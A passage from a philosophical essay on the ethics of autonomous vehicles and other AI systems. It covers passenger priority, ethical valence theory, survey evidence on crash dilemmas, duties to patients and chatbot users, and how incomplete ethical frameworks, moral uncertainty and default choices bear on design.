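One reason to give passengers priority is that the company has a contract with them. A passenger pays a fare and the company promises to carry her safely, but it has made no such promise to a cyclist on the same road.

A system may also owe its passengers more because they depend on it. Someone in a driverless taxi can't brake or steer, and usually can't get out while it is moving. Some legal systems have long demanded extra care from carriers, partly for this reason. California's Civil Code requires anyone who carries people for reward to use "the utmost care and diligence" for their safety, which is more than the reasonable care required by ordinary negligence law. New York's highest court abandoned its similar rule in *Bethel v. New York City Transit Authority* (1998),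 a case about a bus seat that collapsed under a passenger. The court thought that reasonable care already takes the circumstances into account, including how far passengers depend on the carrier.

A passenger may also see the car as acting on her behalf. Most people think a driver may give some priority to her own life, so a passenger might expect a car that drives for her to give her life the same priority. This argument is more convincing for a car she owns than for a taxi, because the taxi company decides how the taxi drives and offers the same service to everyone.

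### The case against

Passengers choose the trip and gain from it, while people outside the vehicle did not agree to the danger and have no seat belts or airbags. As Berkey pointed out, pedestrians also impose almost no risk on anyone else.

The argument from dependence may even favour people outside the car. Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) argues that we have special responsibilities to people who are particularly vulnerable to our actions. A passenger is vulnerable to the car's decisions, but so is a pedestrian in front of it, and if the car hits her, she is more likely to die than the passenger is.

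The argument from contract is open to what Samuel Scheffler calls the distributive objection, that special duties benefit the people inside a relationship at the expense of those outside it. Suppose a company owes the same care to a passenger and a pedestrian until the passenger buys a ticket. If the ticket gives her priority in a crash, the company has sold her some of the pedestrian's safety, and the pedestrian had no part in the sale.

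Companies also have a commercial reason to believe in this duty. Lim and Taeihagh (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs*, warn that perverse incentives can lead a car's software designers to favour some road users over others. Germany's 2022 decree, described earlier, forbids cars from putting their occupants' protection ahead of other people's.

### Protecting someone and endangering someone else

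These arguments are easier to assess if we separate two claims. The first is that a company must do more to protect its passengers than to protect other people. The second is that its cars are permitted to move a danger onto someone outside to spare a passenger.

A stronger duty to protect someone does not entail a permission to harm others for their sake. A mother owes her daughter far more than she owes the boy next door, and she should pay for her daughter's medical treatment before his. But she may not push the boy in front of a lorry to stop it from hitting her daughter. Her duty determines how much of her own money, time and safety she should give up, but she has no right to sacrifice the boy's safety.

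Similarly, a company might have to spend up to $20 million to prevent each expected passenger death, but only up to $10 million to prevent each expected pedestrian death. It would then fit better restraints and inspect its doors more often. The company and its customers would bear the extra cost, and this duty would not permit a car to steer at a pedestrian.

A designer who adds a special duty to the expected-harm rule can easily, by accident, permit the system to endanger people outside it. Suppose a car is about to hit a wall, which would give its passenger a 0.20 risk of death. It could instead mount the pavement, where a pedestrian would face a 0.30 risk and the passenger none. Under the expected-harm rule, the car hits the wall. If the passenger's death counts as *m* deaths, the car mounts the pavement when 0.20*m* exceeds 0.30, or when *m* is above 1.5. The same weight would be harmless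 in a choice between two seat belt designs, which doesn't endanger anyone outside the car. To keep the duty without the permission, the designer needs a separate constraint against endangering people outside.

A lorry with failed brakes is heading for a driverless taxi at the back of a queue. The taxi can pull onto an empty verge, but the lorry will then hit the next car. In *Ducking Harm* (1988), Christopher Boorse and Roy Sorensen discuss the common view that people may dodge a danger even if it then hits someone behind them, though they may not use another person as a shield. If that view is right, the taxi may pull away, and a special duty to its passenger could explain why it should.

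It is harder to say whether a car must endanger its passengers to spare someone already in its path. Ethical valence theory and most of the surveys on passengers concern such cases.

### Ethical valence theory

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, treat everyone near a car as having a claim to safety, which is stronger the more seriously a collision would injure them. Each person also has a valence, which ranks how acceptable the public finds it to protect people like them. A "moral profile" then settles conflicts between the passengers and everyone else. The theory applies only when every available action would endanger someone or break a traffic rule.

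Under one proposed profile, "risk-averse altruism", the car protects whoever has the highest valence unless the risk to its passengers is severe. Under another, "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless the risk to someone with a higher valence is severe. A collision counts as severe if it changes a pedestrian's velocity by more than 6.94 metres per second, or a vehicle's by more than 7.78 metres per second in a frontal impact.

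In the example, the car carries one young person and two adults. It can go straight on and hit a young pedestrian, swerve right into a wall, or swerve left into an oncoming car carrying a young person and an old one. The pedestrian has the highest valence and the car's own passengers have the lowest. Harm is the change in velocity multiplied by a vulnerability factor. Each manoeuvre usually has a 0.8 probability of going as planned, so the expected harms include some risk from unintended collisions. The table leaves out the option of hitting the oncoming car because it has the highest total at both speeds.

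| Expected harm | Wall, at 15 m/s | Pedestrian, at 15 m/s | Wall, at 7.5 m/s | Pedestrian, at 7.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car's passengers | 12.64 | 2.46 | 4.86 | 1.12 |
| People in the oncoming car | 0 | 1.68 | 0 | 1.08 |
| Pedestrian | 1.57 | 12.57 | 0.56 | 4.51 |
| Total | 14.21 | 16.71 | 5.42 | 6.71 |

At 15 metres per second, either collision would be severe. The altruistic profile stops protecting the pedestrian because hitting the wall would seriously endanger the passengers, so the car hits the pedestrian. The egoistic profile stops protecting the passengers because the pedestrian is in serious danger, so the car hits the wall. At half the speed, neither collision is severe and both choices reverse. The "altruistic" car therefore avoids the pedestrian only at the lower speed, where he would probably survive being hit, and hits him at the speed where he is most likely to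 die.

The thresholds also produce sudden changes in behaviour. The altruistic car hits the wall if the impact would change its velocity by 7.7 metres per second, but hits the pedestrian if the change would be 7.9. A car's estimate could easily be wrong by 0.2 metres per second.

The pedestrian in the example is straight ahead, so a car that hits him has not diverted a danger onto him. But the profiles compare only harms and valences, so the results would be the same if the wall were straight ahead and the pedestrian off to one side, provided the possible collisions were the same. The theory therefore cannot distinguish passengers who refuse to take on a danger from passengers who shift their own danger onto someone else.

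Valences raise another problem because the example ranks people partly by age, which the German commission's rules forbid. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that categories based on vulnerability, such as cyclist and pedestrian, might be acceptable.

### The later algorithm

The 2020 theory compares individual claims without adding them together. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023), Evans, de Moura and colleagues offer several decision rules. One is the plain expected-harm rule, and another multiplies each person's expected harm by a weight for their valence. They observe that utilitarianism, unlike contractualism, does not naturally accommodate a passenger's claim to partial treatment, so the weight has to account for that claim.

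With the figures in the table, a car following the unweighted rule hits the wall at both speeds. At 15 metres per second, it hits the pedestrian instead if harm to its passengers counts for about 1.25 times as much as harm to other people. At 7.5 metres per second, the weight has to reach about 1.35. A fairly small preference for passengers can therefore change who gets hurt.

The result also depends on whether the rule adds up harm per vehicle or per person. The tables in the 2020 paper give one figure for each vehicle, however many people are in it. If we count that figure once per occupant, three times for the car and twice for the oncoming car, the total at 15 metres per second is 39.5 for the wall and 23.3 for the pedestrian. At 7.5 metres per second, the totals are 15.1 and 10.0. The car then hits the pedestrian at both speeds, even though the rule gives its passengers no special weight.

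A third rule, which draws on Rawls, minimises the largest expected harm while keeping everyone else's below a danger threshold. At 7.5 metres per second with equal weights, it narrowly favours hitting the pedestrian, because his expected harm of 4.51 is less than the passengers' 4.86. If his harm counted for 8% more than theirs, the rule would favour hitting the wall. The rule first excludes any action that breaks the traffic code or endangers people who had no part in creating the emergency, so it could give passengers extra weight without letting the car steer at someone on the pavement.

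### What people say they want

Evans and colleagues want public opinion to help set the valences and profiles. The best-known evidence on that opinion is *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016), which reports six online surveys with 1,928 participants in the United States. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

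Survey participants were less keen to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people. One survey asked them to imagine riding with a family member. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) later used the scenario to test language models, in a wording where the car can either plunge off a bridge or kill 20 pedestrians. On a scale up to 100, participants' median likelihood of buying a car was 50 if it protected its passengers and 19 if it minimised casualties. In a different survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. They gave the algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 when rating what they would buy.

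Participants were also reluctant to buy a regulated car. Their median likelihood of buying a car that the government required to minimise casualties was 21, compared with 59 for an unregulated car. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a rule might lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. Suppose that automated cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and that a rule to minimise casualties would prevent ten more. If the rule delayed the cars by four days, the delay would lead to about 11 deaths, more than the rule would prevent in its first year. The argument is weaker for taxis, because passengers booking a ride are not buying the car and may never think about how it would crash.

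In these scenarios, the car had to swerve to sacrifice its passenger, so someone who disapproved may have wanted to protect the passenger or may just have disliked swerving. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) separated these preferences by varying nine features of a crash at once. Visitors to its website from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million choices between two outcomes. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers was weak.

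Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the Moral Machine website forced people to choose between victims even if they wanted cars to treat everyone equally. They gave 1,129 people in the United States and Britain a forced choice and gave another 1,223 the extra option of equal treatment. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women over men, while 97.9% of the second group chose to treat them equally. Equal treatment was also the second group's most popular answer when the choice was between passengers and pedestrians.

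In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the equal option did not mention killing, which made it more attractive. When Bigman and Gray changed the wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Awad and colleagues also reported data from 585,531 users who had set a slider for each preference. The most common position on passengers and pedestrians was the midpoint. Under all three methods, then, people gave little weight to whether someone was inside or outside the car, at least when they judged as observers.

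People's answers to crash dilemmas change when they imagine being involved. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, participants who took the pedestrian's perspective were more willing to sacrifice the passenger than those who took the passenger's. Even so, most of those who took the passenger's perspective would sacrifice the passenger to save two or more pedestrians. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, participants chose between saving two passengers and saving one pedestrian. Among those who took the pedestrian's perspective, 4.3% sacrificed the pedestrian when they answered intuitively, compared with 60% when they deliberated.

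A designer could hardly base a rule on answers that vary this much. Even stable answers would not show that wanting protection gives a passenger a claim against a pedestrian. Surveys are more useful for finding out what passengers expect. If most believe that a taxi will always protect them first, and it won't, the company should tell them that it won't before they get in.

### Patients

Doctors have clearer special duties than car companies. The World Medical Association's pledge for physicians includes the words "The health and well-being of my patient will be my first consideration". But researchers usually judge clinical software by its average effect on many patients.

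Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool, based on a language model, that warned them of possible mistakes, and they made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. A tool that reduces errors overall can still cause new ones. If 100 diagnostic errors fell to 84, the tool might have prevented 16 and caused none, or prevented 30 and caused 14. A clinic would not necessarily have wronged those 14 patients, since careful doctors also make mistakes. But if a doctor abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the tool's warning, without looking at the patient's test results, the patient could fairly complain that he had not taken care of her, even though the tool had prevented errors for 30 others.

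The conflict can also arise when a hospital has information about one patient that its general policy ignores. Suppose software alerts nurses to signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If it reports every weak sign, false alarms slow the nurses down and 40 patients die each year. If it suppresses weak signs, 30 die. One patient's record shows that she is having chemotherapy, which can mask the usual signs of infection, so a weak sign in her case is urgent. If the hospital suppresses her alert, it fails her even though it chose the policy with fewer deaths, because it could have made an exception for her that added only a few alarms. But if thousands of patients needed exceptions, the false alarms would return, and the hospital would have to weigh her care against other people's.

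A special duty to a patient has the same limit as one to a passenger. Software that books a patient's appointments may press for an early scan, but it must not exaggerate her symptoms to put her ahead of someone sicker.

### Users of conversational assistants

It is less clear what a company owes to people who talk to its software. Most of them have not been promised care as a doctor's patients have, and the terms of use usually disclaim any such promise. But some come to depend on an assistant. If the company designed it to be a companion, it encouraged that dependence, and a disclaimer is a poor reason to deny responsibility for it.

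OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. In difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, a new model behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous one, according to the company's automated checks. If real conversations improved too, many people were better off, but someone who still received a bad reply could ask whether the company had taken reasonable care of her.

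A reply that follows the company's policy may still fail a particular person. Giving the number of a crisis line is sensible for most people at risk. But suppose a user writes that she rang the line an hour ago and nobody answered. An assistant that only repeats the number is following a policy that may well reduce harm across all users, but it isn't responding to what she said. A better reply would leave nobody else worse off, so the company cannot excuse the bad one as necessary to help other users.

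California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, gives users of companion chatbots some protection through both a general rule and an individual right to sue. Operators must maintain a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. Anyone injured by a violation may sue, which treats the duty as one the operator owes to that person. If the operator followed an adequate protocol and still failed to protect a user, she would have to rely on other law, such as negligence.

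## Do these cases show that the ethical frameworks are incomplete?

A critic who calls an ethical framework incomplete may mean that it gives no verdict on a case, that it depends on a number it cannot supply, that it requires two actions that cannot both be done, or that it gives a clear verdict but leaves out a relevant reason. Fixing one of these faults can leave the others in place.

Most philosophers who discuss incompleteness mean that a theory fails to guide action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, this happens when a theory recommends incompatible actions or recommends nothing. The philosopher Thomas Hill calls the cases where it recommends nothing "gaps". A framework that leaves out a relevant reason still gives guidance, so the omission is easier to miss.

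### The four faults in the two cases

The expected-harm rule always ranks the options once a designer has fixed its inputs, but it cannot supply those inputs, such as how many serious injuries are as bad as a death. Its ranking also does not depend on who was safe before the car turned. The totals would be the same if the cyclist in the next lane were instead a second pedestrian who had run out and faced the same risks.

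The duty-of-care rule settles the swerve case by forbidding the car to endanger the cyclist. But the rule governs how a car drives near people, not how many people a fleet kills in a year. If both versions of the software keep the required distances, it gives no reason to prefer either.

| Framework | Swerve case | Software update case | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-harm rule | Swerve | Install | Ignores who is drawn into danger, and needs weights for injuries |
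| Duty-of-care rule | Brake | No verdict | Says little about fleet totals |
| Constraint above a risk threshold | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold and whose risk it covers | Needs a number |
| Absolute duty not to injure anyone | Forbids both options, if braking also injures | Forbids both options | Requires the impossible |

### Is the missing reason a mistake?

A consequentialist can reply that the expected-harm rule leaves out nothing that matters. People's feeling that steering at the cyclist is worse than hitting the pedestrian may be an error. Many psychologists think that moral emotions are fast, automatic responses that evolved because they helped people live together. Such a response could occur whenever someone breaks a familiar rule, even with good reason.

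Consequentialists can also raise the paradox of deontology. If harming people is so bad, it seems odd to forbid harming one person when this would prevent two others from being harmed in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), David Phillips, a sympathetic reader of Ross, responds by dropping the separate duty not to injure. Phillips suggests that harming is worse than failing to help because it involves wanting or willing something bad. This account would give the cyclist little protection, since the designers would be glad if their car missed her.

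Ross thought that a theory could not overrule moral convictions in this way. In his chapter *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), he compares them to the observations a scientist relies on. He accepts that some convictions are illusions, but thinks we should reject one only if it conflicts with others that survive reflection better. Consequentialists rely on convictions too, including that every death counts the same.

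This doesn't show that the feeling about the cyclist is correct. Ross accepted that some strong moral aversions might be relics of old taboos. One way to check is to look at what prompts the feeling. It would plainly be an error if people objected to steering left but not right. But if they object because the cyclist was safe and in her proper lane, those facts could well matter.

The reply is weaker against the complaint about the software update. People have to work out from yearly death rates that the update doubles a cyclist's risk before they can object to it, so their objection is harder to dismiss as an automatic aversion.

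### Several duties and a judgement

A framework might avoid ignoring reasons by including more than one kind of duty. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) listed "prima facie" duties to keep promises, repair wrongs, return favours, promote justice, improve oneself, help others and avoid injuring them. Each counts for or against an act, but other duties can outweigh it. Ross held that people should do whatever has the best overall balance of these considerations.

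Like Foot, Ross thought that the duty not to injure was stricter than the duty to help. This favours braking only if a braking car does not itself injure the pedestrian. Ross also thought that implicit promises create duties, and a company that sends its cars out under the traffic code has arguably promised the cyclist that they will keep out of her way.

In the software update case, the duty to help favours installing the update because it saves three lives. Justice, which Ross understood as the distribution of happiness in proportion to merit, counts against it because cyclists presumably deserve safety as much as car occupants do.

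But Ross had no general rule for weighing duties. He compared the task to judging a poem, which people don't do by adding up its good and bad lines. Rawls objected that without criteria for weighing principles, rational discussion comes to an end, and he called this kind of theory "half a conception". Ross had argued that his opponents were no better off, since a utilitarian who values both knowledge and pleasure also has to judge how much of one is worth how much of the other. His argument applies to a rule that counts both deaths and injuries, but not to one that counts only deaths.

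Engineers face a greater difficulty because Ross expected someone to study each situation before judging it. A car has no time for this, so people would have to make the judgements beforehand. Suppose a panel decides that the car should brake in the original swerve case but swerve if three pedestrians are in the road, each at the same risk as the first. For both judgements to hold, the cyclist's death must count as more than 1.44 other deaths but less than 4.48. A few more judgements would narrow the range. However, Ross thought that whether an act is right depends on its whole nature, so a weight fitted to some cases might be wrong for the next.

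### When every option is wrong

Some philosophers think that duties can conflict in a way that no judgement can resolve. In a genuine moral dilemma, someone ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both, and neither duty overrides the other. The standard example comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a Nazi guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will die. If she refuses, he will have both killed.

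Critics reply that such dilemmas conflict with two plausible principles. If someone ought to do each of two things, it seems she ought to do both. But if she ought to do something, she must be able to do it, and Sophie cannot save both children. The critics conclude that her only duty is to save one child or the other.

The swerve case is a doubtful example, because the pedestrian and cyclist do not face equal risks and only one of them stepped out. Not knowing which duty is stronger doesn't show that neither is stronger. The case would be a better example if both duties were absolute. The philosopher Lisa Tessman argues that some moral requirements are non-negotiable, meaning that no benefit can make up for breaching them, and that these requirements can conflict with each other.

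A company can also create the conflict, for instance by letting its cars drive too fast to stop in time. Some critics of the idea of moral dilemmas accept that people can create one for themselves through their own wrongdoing. Hill objects that morality should still guide people in whatever situation they are now in. Engineers need such guidance in any case, because the software has to do something even if an earlier mistake caused the emergency.

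Defenders of dilemmas often appeal to moral residue, the guilt or debt that remains after someone has made the best available choice. Sophie will feel guilty whichever child she saves. If guilt is appropriate only after wrongdoing, she does wrong either way. But what she feels may be closer to regret, which does not imply wrongdoing. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic will regret the pain but need not think she acted wrongly.

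Another of the encyclopedia's examples is much like a robotaxi crash. Bill is driving safely and has the right of way when Johnny, a seven-year-old on a sled, slides under his car and dies. Bill could not have seen him coming. He feels guilty anyway, and it is hard to imagine him thinking he owes Johnny's parents nothing because he wasn't at fault.

A car cannot feel guilt, but its makers can still owe something to the person it injures. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a small promise in order to help a person in need should make it up to the person they promised. Similarly, if the car swerves, the company owes the cyclist an explanation and help with what she has lost, even if swerving was right. If the car brakes, the company owes the pedestrian the same, though perhaps less if he was careless. After the software update, the company cannot tell which of the four cyclists who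 die each year the old software would have spared, so it would have to treat all four families as having a claim.

A duty to compensate victims covers what should happen after the car has chosen, which the expected-harm rule leaves out. It does not help the car choose, and it could do harm if the company came to regard compensation as the price of running people over.

### Options that nobody can rank precisely

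Suppose a designer has thought carefully about the swerve case and cannot say that either option is better. If the options were equally good, reducing the cyclist's risk from 0.25 to 0.24 would make swerving better. If she still cannot say which is better after that change, the options were probably not equally good.

One possible explanation is that one option is better without her knowing it. Alternatively, the options may be impossible to compare, or "better" may be too vague to settle the matter. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues for another possibility, that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such things "on a par", and one of her examples is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo.

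Part of her argument, applied to the swerve case, might start with a swerve that is certain to kill the cyclist, which is clearly worse than braking, and then lower the cyclist's risk by 0.01 at a time. If such a small change can never make two comparable options incomparable, swerving and braking are still comparable when the risk reaches 0.25.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. *Parity and Comparability* raises the concern that the small-steps principle assumes what Chang needs to prove. These objections cast doubt on the claim that hard cases are comparable, but the designer still has two options that she cannot rank.

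If Chang is right, an ordinary cost function cannot represent the designer's view, because it must either rank one path as better or give both the same cost. If the costs are the same, the slightest improvement to one path breaks the tie. An engineer could have the planner return both paths and use a separate rule to pick one, such as braking by default.

That works for one emergency but can go wrong over a series of decisions. Suppose the old software and the update are on a par, and a third version is identical to the old software except that it kills one more car occupant every ten years. This difference is so small that the third version is presumably also on a par with the update. The company could then install the update and later replace it with the third version. Neither step would be a mistake, but the fleet would end up worse than it began, with no benefit to anyone. To prevent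 this, the company must compare each new version with all the earlier ones, not just the one it replaces.

### Uncertainty about which theory is right

A designer may think that one ethical theory is correct without being sure which. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Moral Uncertainty* (2017), Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim recommend that programmers treat this uncertainty much like uncertainty about facts. The programmer multiplies the value that each theory gives an option by her credence in that theory (how likely she thinks it is to be true) and adds up the results. If she always followed the theory she finds most likely, she would ignore how much is at stake if another one is true. A chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) calls Bhargava and Kim's approach maximising expected choiceworthiness.

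Suppose the designer has a credence of 0.6 in consequentialism, which makes swerving better by 0.11 deaths. She has a credence of 0.4 in a theory with a constraint against endangering uninvolved people, which makes braking better by some amount *d*. The expected advantage of swerving is

0.6 × 0.11 − 0.4 × *d*

so the car should swerve if *d* is less than 0.165. To find *d*, she has to express the constraint in the same units as deaths.

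| How the designer compares the theories | Expected advantage of swerving | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Each theory's best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Swerve |
| Killing an uninvolved person is as bad as two other deaths (*d* = 0.14) | 0.066 − 0.056 = 0.01 | Swerve |
| Killing an uninvolved person is as bad as three other deaths (*d* = 0.39) | 0.066 − 0.156 = −0.09 | Brake |
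| Endangering an uninvolved person is infinitely bad | Minus infinity | Brake |

Her credences are the same in every row, so the verdict changes only because the theories are compared differently. In the third row, the car should swerve only if her credence in consequentialism is above 0.78. In the last row, even a one-in-a-million credence in the constraint would determine the verdict. The first row avoids this, but only by assuming that the choice is equally important under each theory.

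The software update raises the same problem. Suppose the designer's second theory gives extra weight to cyclists' deaths, because cyclists already face the greatest risk. With the same credences, the company should install the update only if that theory gives a cyclist's death less than 4.75 times the weight of another death.

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that more elaborate methods, including an imaginary parliament in which theories vote against each other, also have a version of this exchange-rate problem. In the swerve case, a simple vote by credence would give the same result as the first row, because there are only two options.

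The designer also needs a way to set these credences. TU Delft describes work by Andreia Martinho, Maarten Kroesen and Caspar Chorus that uses a statistical model to sort people into a few groups by the choices they make. A designer could use the size of each group as her credence in its moral view. This is practical, but it treats a view's popularity as evidence that it is true. If 95% of people never cycle, their views about cyclists may be common because they are convenient for people who don't cycle.

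Moral uncertainty is a good reason not to build a car as if one moral theory were certainly true. But designers who account for that uncertainty have to choose another number, and it is harder to inspect than a weight for injuries because it is used to weigh whole theories against each other.

### The case against a single objective

Eckersley thinks AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a single objective function, by which he means a complete ranking of outcomes from best to worst. His argument uses impossibility theorems from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several of these theorems.

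One theorem can be illustrated with invented welfare scores:

1. A thousand people each have an excellent life, with a score of 100. Raise them to 101 and add 999,000 people whose lives are barely good, with a score of 1. Nobody is worse off, so the result seems no worse.
2. Give all million people a score of 2. This is more equal and has a higher total, so it seems at least as good.
3. Raise everybody to 3, which is clearly better.
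4. Compare this with the original thousand people. Most of us think that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely good. If this is one, the original must be at least as good as the result of step 3.

Together, the four judgements imply that the population of a million people at 3 is better than the original thousand, and also that the original thousand is at least as good as the million. Any complete and consistent ranking must therefore reject at least one of the four judgements.

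Eckersley proposes giving the system an uncertain objective. In one version, the system can leave some outcomes unranked. He proves that at least two comparisons in the circle must then be uncertain, because if all but one were settled, they would settle the last one too. Chang offers a related solution in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, which is to let some of the outcomes be on a par.

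In the other version, the system assigns a probability to each comparison. At least one of the four judgements must be false, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1. At least one of those probabilities must therefore be a quarter or more. For a circle with *n* steps, at least one must be 1/*n* or more.

The theorems do not show that the expected-harm rule is inconsistent in the swerve or software update cases. Neither case requires comparing populations of different sizes, and preferences between only two options cannot form a cycle. Eckersley regards trolley-like choices as a tiny part of what cars do. He has in mind systems such as autonomous weapons and software that allocates medical care. He thinks similar problems are likely wherever objectives such as freedom and fairness compete, but he does not prove it.

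It is also unclear how a system should act when it cannot rank its options. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a better option, and admits that none of these is ideal. In the swerve case, doing nothing would be worse than braking, and the car would have no time to ask anyone. A company deciding about the update can ask people, but if the update would save three lives a year, every four months of consultation would lead to one more death on average.

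### Choosing the defaults

A car's makers cannot leave the swerve case undecided, as a person can, because their software will send some command to the brakes and steering in every situation, including those that nobody considered. Where an ethical framework has a gap, the car will follow a default that somebody either chose or failed to notice.

Default choices also favour some people over others. Braking whenever the theories disagree protects the cyclist but endangers the pedestrian. Keeping the old software until everybody agrees protects cyclists but leaves car occupants and pedestrians at greater risk. Either default may be reasonable, but it needs a defence as much as the alternative does.

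Since experts disagree about the theories, many people would prefer a public body to choose the defaults. Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that research on aligning AI with human values tends to rely on combining many people's views, often only implicitly. An open procedure at least lets people see how officials combine those views. It is well suited to setting missing numbers, such as the weight given to an injury, because any value within a reasonable range may be acceptable as long as every company uses the same one.

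Voting works less well when people disagree about which reasons matter. Suppose three equally large groups rank three rules for the swerve case.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists | Always brake | Swerve only for children | Swerve whenever it lowers the total |
| Parents | Swerve only for children | Swerve whenever it lowers the total | Always brake |
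| Safety campaigners | Swerve whenever it lowers the total | Always brake | Swerve only for children |

Two of the three groups prefer always braking to swerving only for children, two prefer swerving only for children to swerving whenever it lowers the total, and two prefer swerving whenever it lowers the total to always braking. If officials hold a vote between two of the rules and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can avoid every difficulty of this kind.

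If everyone voted for their own safety, about 95% would support the software update, but such a vote would treat cyclists badly. Giving cyclists a veto would be too strict, for the same reason that a test allowing no group's risk to rise is too strict. The organisers would have to decide how much say each group should have, which is close to deciding how much that group's risk should count.

A citizens' panel that hears from cyclists and has to publish its reasons would probably do better than a poll. Its members could ask whether engineers can save the same lives without endangering cyclists, a question that a yes-or-no vote leaves out. They could get the answer wrong, though, and a cyclist whose risk has doubled can accept that the procedure was fair but still object to the result. Regular reviews using crash figures for each group would let her reopen the question.
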